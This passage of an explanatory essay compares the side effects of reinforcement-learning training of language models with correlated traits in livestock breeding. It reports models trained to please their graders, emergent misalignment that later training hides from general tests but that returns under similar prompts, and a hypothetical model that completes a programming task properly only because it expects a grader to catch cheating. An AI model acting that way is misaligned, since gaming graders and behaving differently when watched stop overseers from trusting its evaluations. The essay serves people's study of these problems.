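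The trained skill itself is easier to forecast than the side effects of training. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that most of the improvement in reasoning lies along a single direction in the changes to the model, and that early versions of the model are enough to predict where that direction will lead. Similarly, breeders' forecasts stay accurate longer for the trait they select than for the traits that change with it.

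Correlations between traits can also be useful. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a model on realistic conversations that tested traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction. The model did better than a comparison model, trained with the same amount of computing, on more than 80 percent of over 50 separate tests. Breeders had similar luck when selection for longevity also protected fertility.

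Much of this work still depends on people watching the model closely. When Anthropic began training Claude to have a particular character, it relied on researchers to check how each trait changed the model's behaviour, according to RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training*.

### Where the comparison breaks down

AI developers have far better controls than breeders do. A control strain of livestock can drift genetically, become inbred or adapt to its housing, but developers can save an exact copy of a model at any point in its training, and the copy does not change. They can also repeat a training run with one thing changed, whereas nobody can rerun the last forty years of Holstein breeding without selection for milk.

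Outsiders can use such copies if developers release them. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that reinforcement learning had made versions of one OpenAI model more inclined to please whoever graded them. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. One failed replication cannot show which difference between the models matters, but it suggests that a side effect measured in one model may not carry over to another, just as correlations differed between lines of pigs and chickens.

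Developers can also correct mistakes faster than breeders can. OpenAI started to withdraw its flattering update in three days, whereas breeders need years to change a genetic trend. But further training does not always remove a harm. *Knowingly Wrong* describes work by Dubiński and colleagues in which later training on harmless data hid emergent misalignment from general tests, but the models still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original training data. Pig breeders had a similar problem because pigs with one copy of the halothane allele passed the gas test.

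Unlike a pig, however, a language model may recognize that it is being tested. Meinke gives the example of a model that could cheat on a programming task by writing code that merely passes the checks. It reasons that a grader would probably catch this, so it does the task properly. It behaves well in the test but might cheat if it thought nobody was checking. Records from such tests can therefore be misleading in a way that milk records are not.

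AI researchers also have no counterpart to the published tables of genetic correlations. The closest equivalent may be an OpenAI analysis of 13 models on 33 alignment tests. PaperAgent's *What Drives AI Model Evolution?* summarises it as evidence that a few underlying traits drive results in many areas. But with only 13 models, two unrelated tests would show a correlation beyond ±0.3 about a third of the time. The models also come from one company, so they are hardly independent.

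Even a good table might soon go out of date. Researchers have found that one model can pick up another's preferences by training on its output, even when the output seems unrelated to them. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tracks this process for colour preferences. Broad shifts shared by many traits came first, and more specific patterns developed later. When the first model favoured vermilion, the second model's preferences for red and scarlet ended up rising more than its preference for vermilion.

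Breeders can weigh a chicken or count the days from a cow's calving to her next conception, but researchers have not settled which traits of a language model belong in the table. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, thinks the language researchers now use to describe these models is probably holding back the science, and would prefer terms that better match what training changes.

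Some writers reject any comparison between AI training and selection. Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that evolution is a poor guide to AI training because it acts on genes, which only set up the brain and how it learns. Each animal then has to learn its behaviour afresh, whereas training adjusts the network that produces the behaviour. Later that year, Pope and Nora Belrose added that developers can inspect and alter every part of a network, which nobody can do with an animal's brain. Both points apply to breeding as well as to natural selection.

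Soubki and colleagues defend the comparison by citing Darwin's remark that selecting for one peculiarity will almost certainly modify others. They also cite the silver foxes that Dmitry Belyaev began breeding for tameness in 1959. Within a few generations, the foxes also had floppy ears, curled tails and spotted coats. The foxes are a weaker example than they seem, because they came from Canadian fur-farm stock in which some of these traits already existed, as Lord and colleagues pointed out in 2019.

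The Price equation holds for any population whose members become more or less common, for whatever reason, so the fact that it applies to both breeding and AI training does not show that the causes are the same. Pope's objection is a good reason not to infer from a cow or a fox which side effects a language model will have, but it does not make side effects any less likely, because a trait only has to be correlated with the reward to spread.
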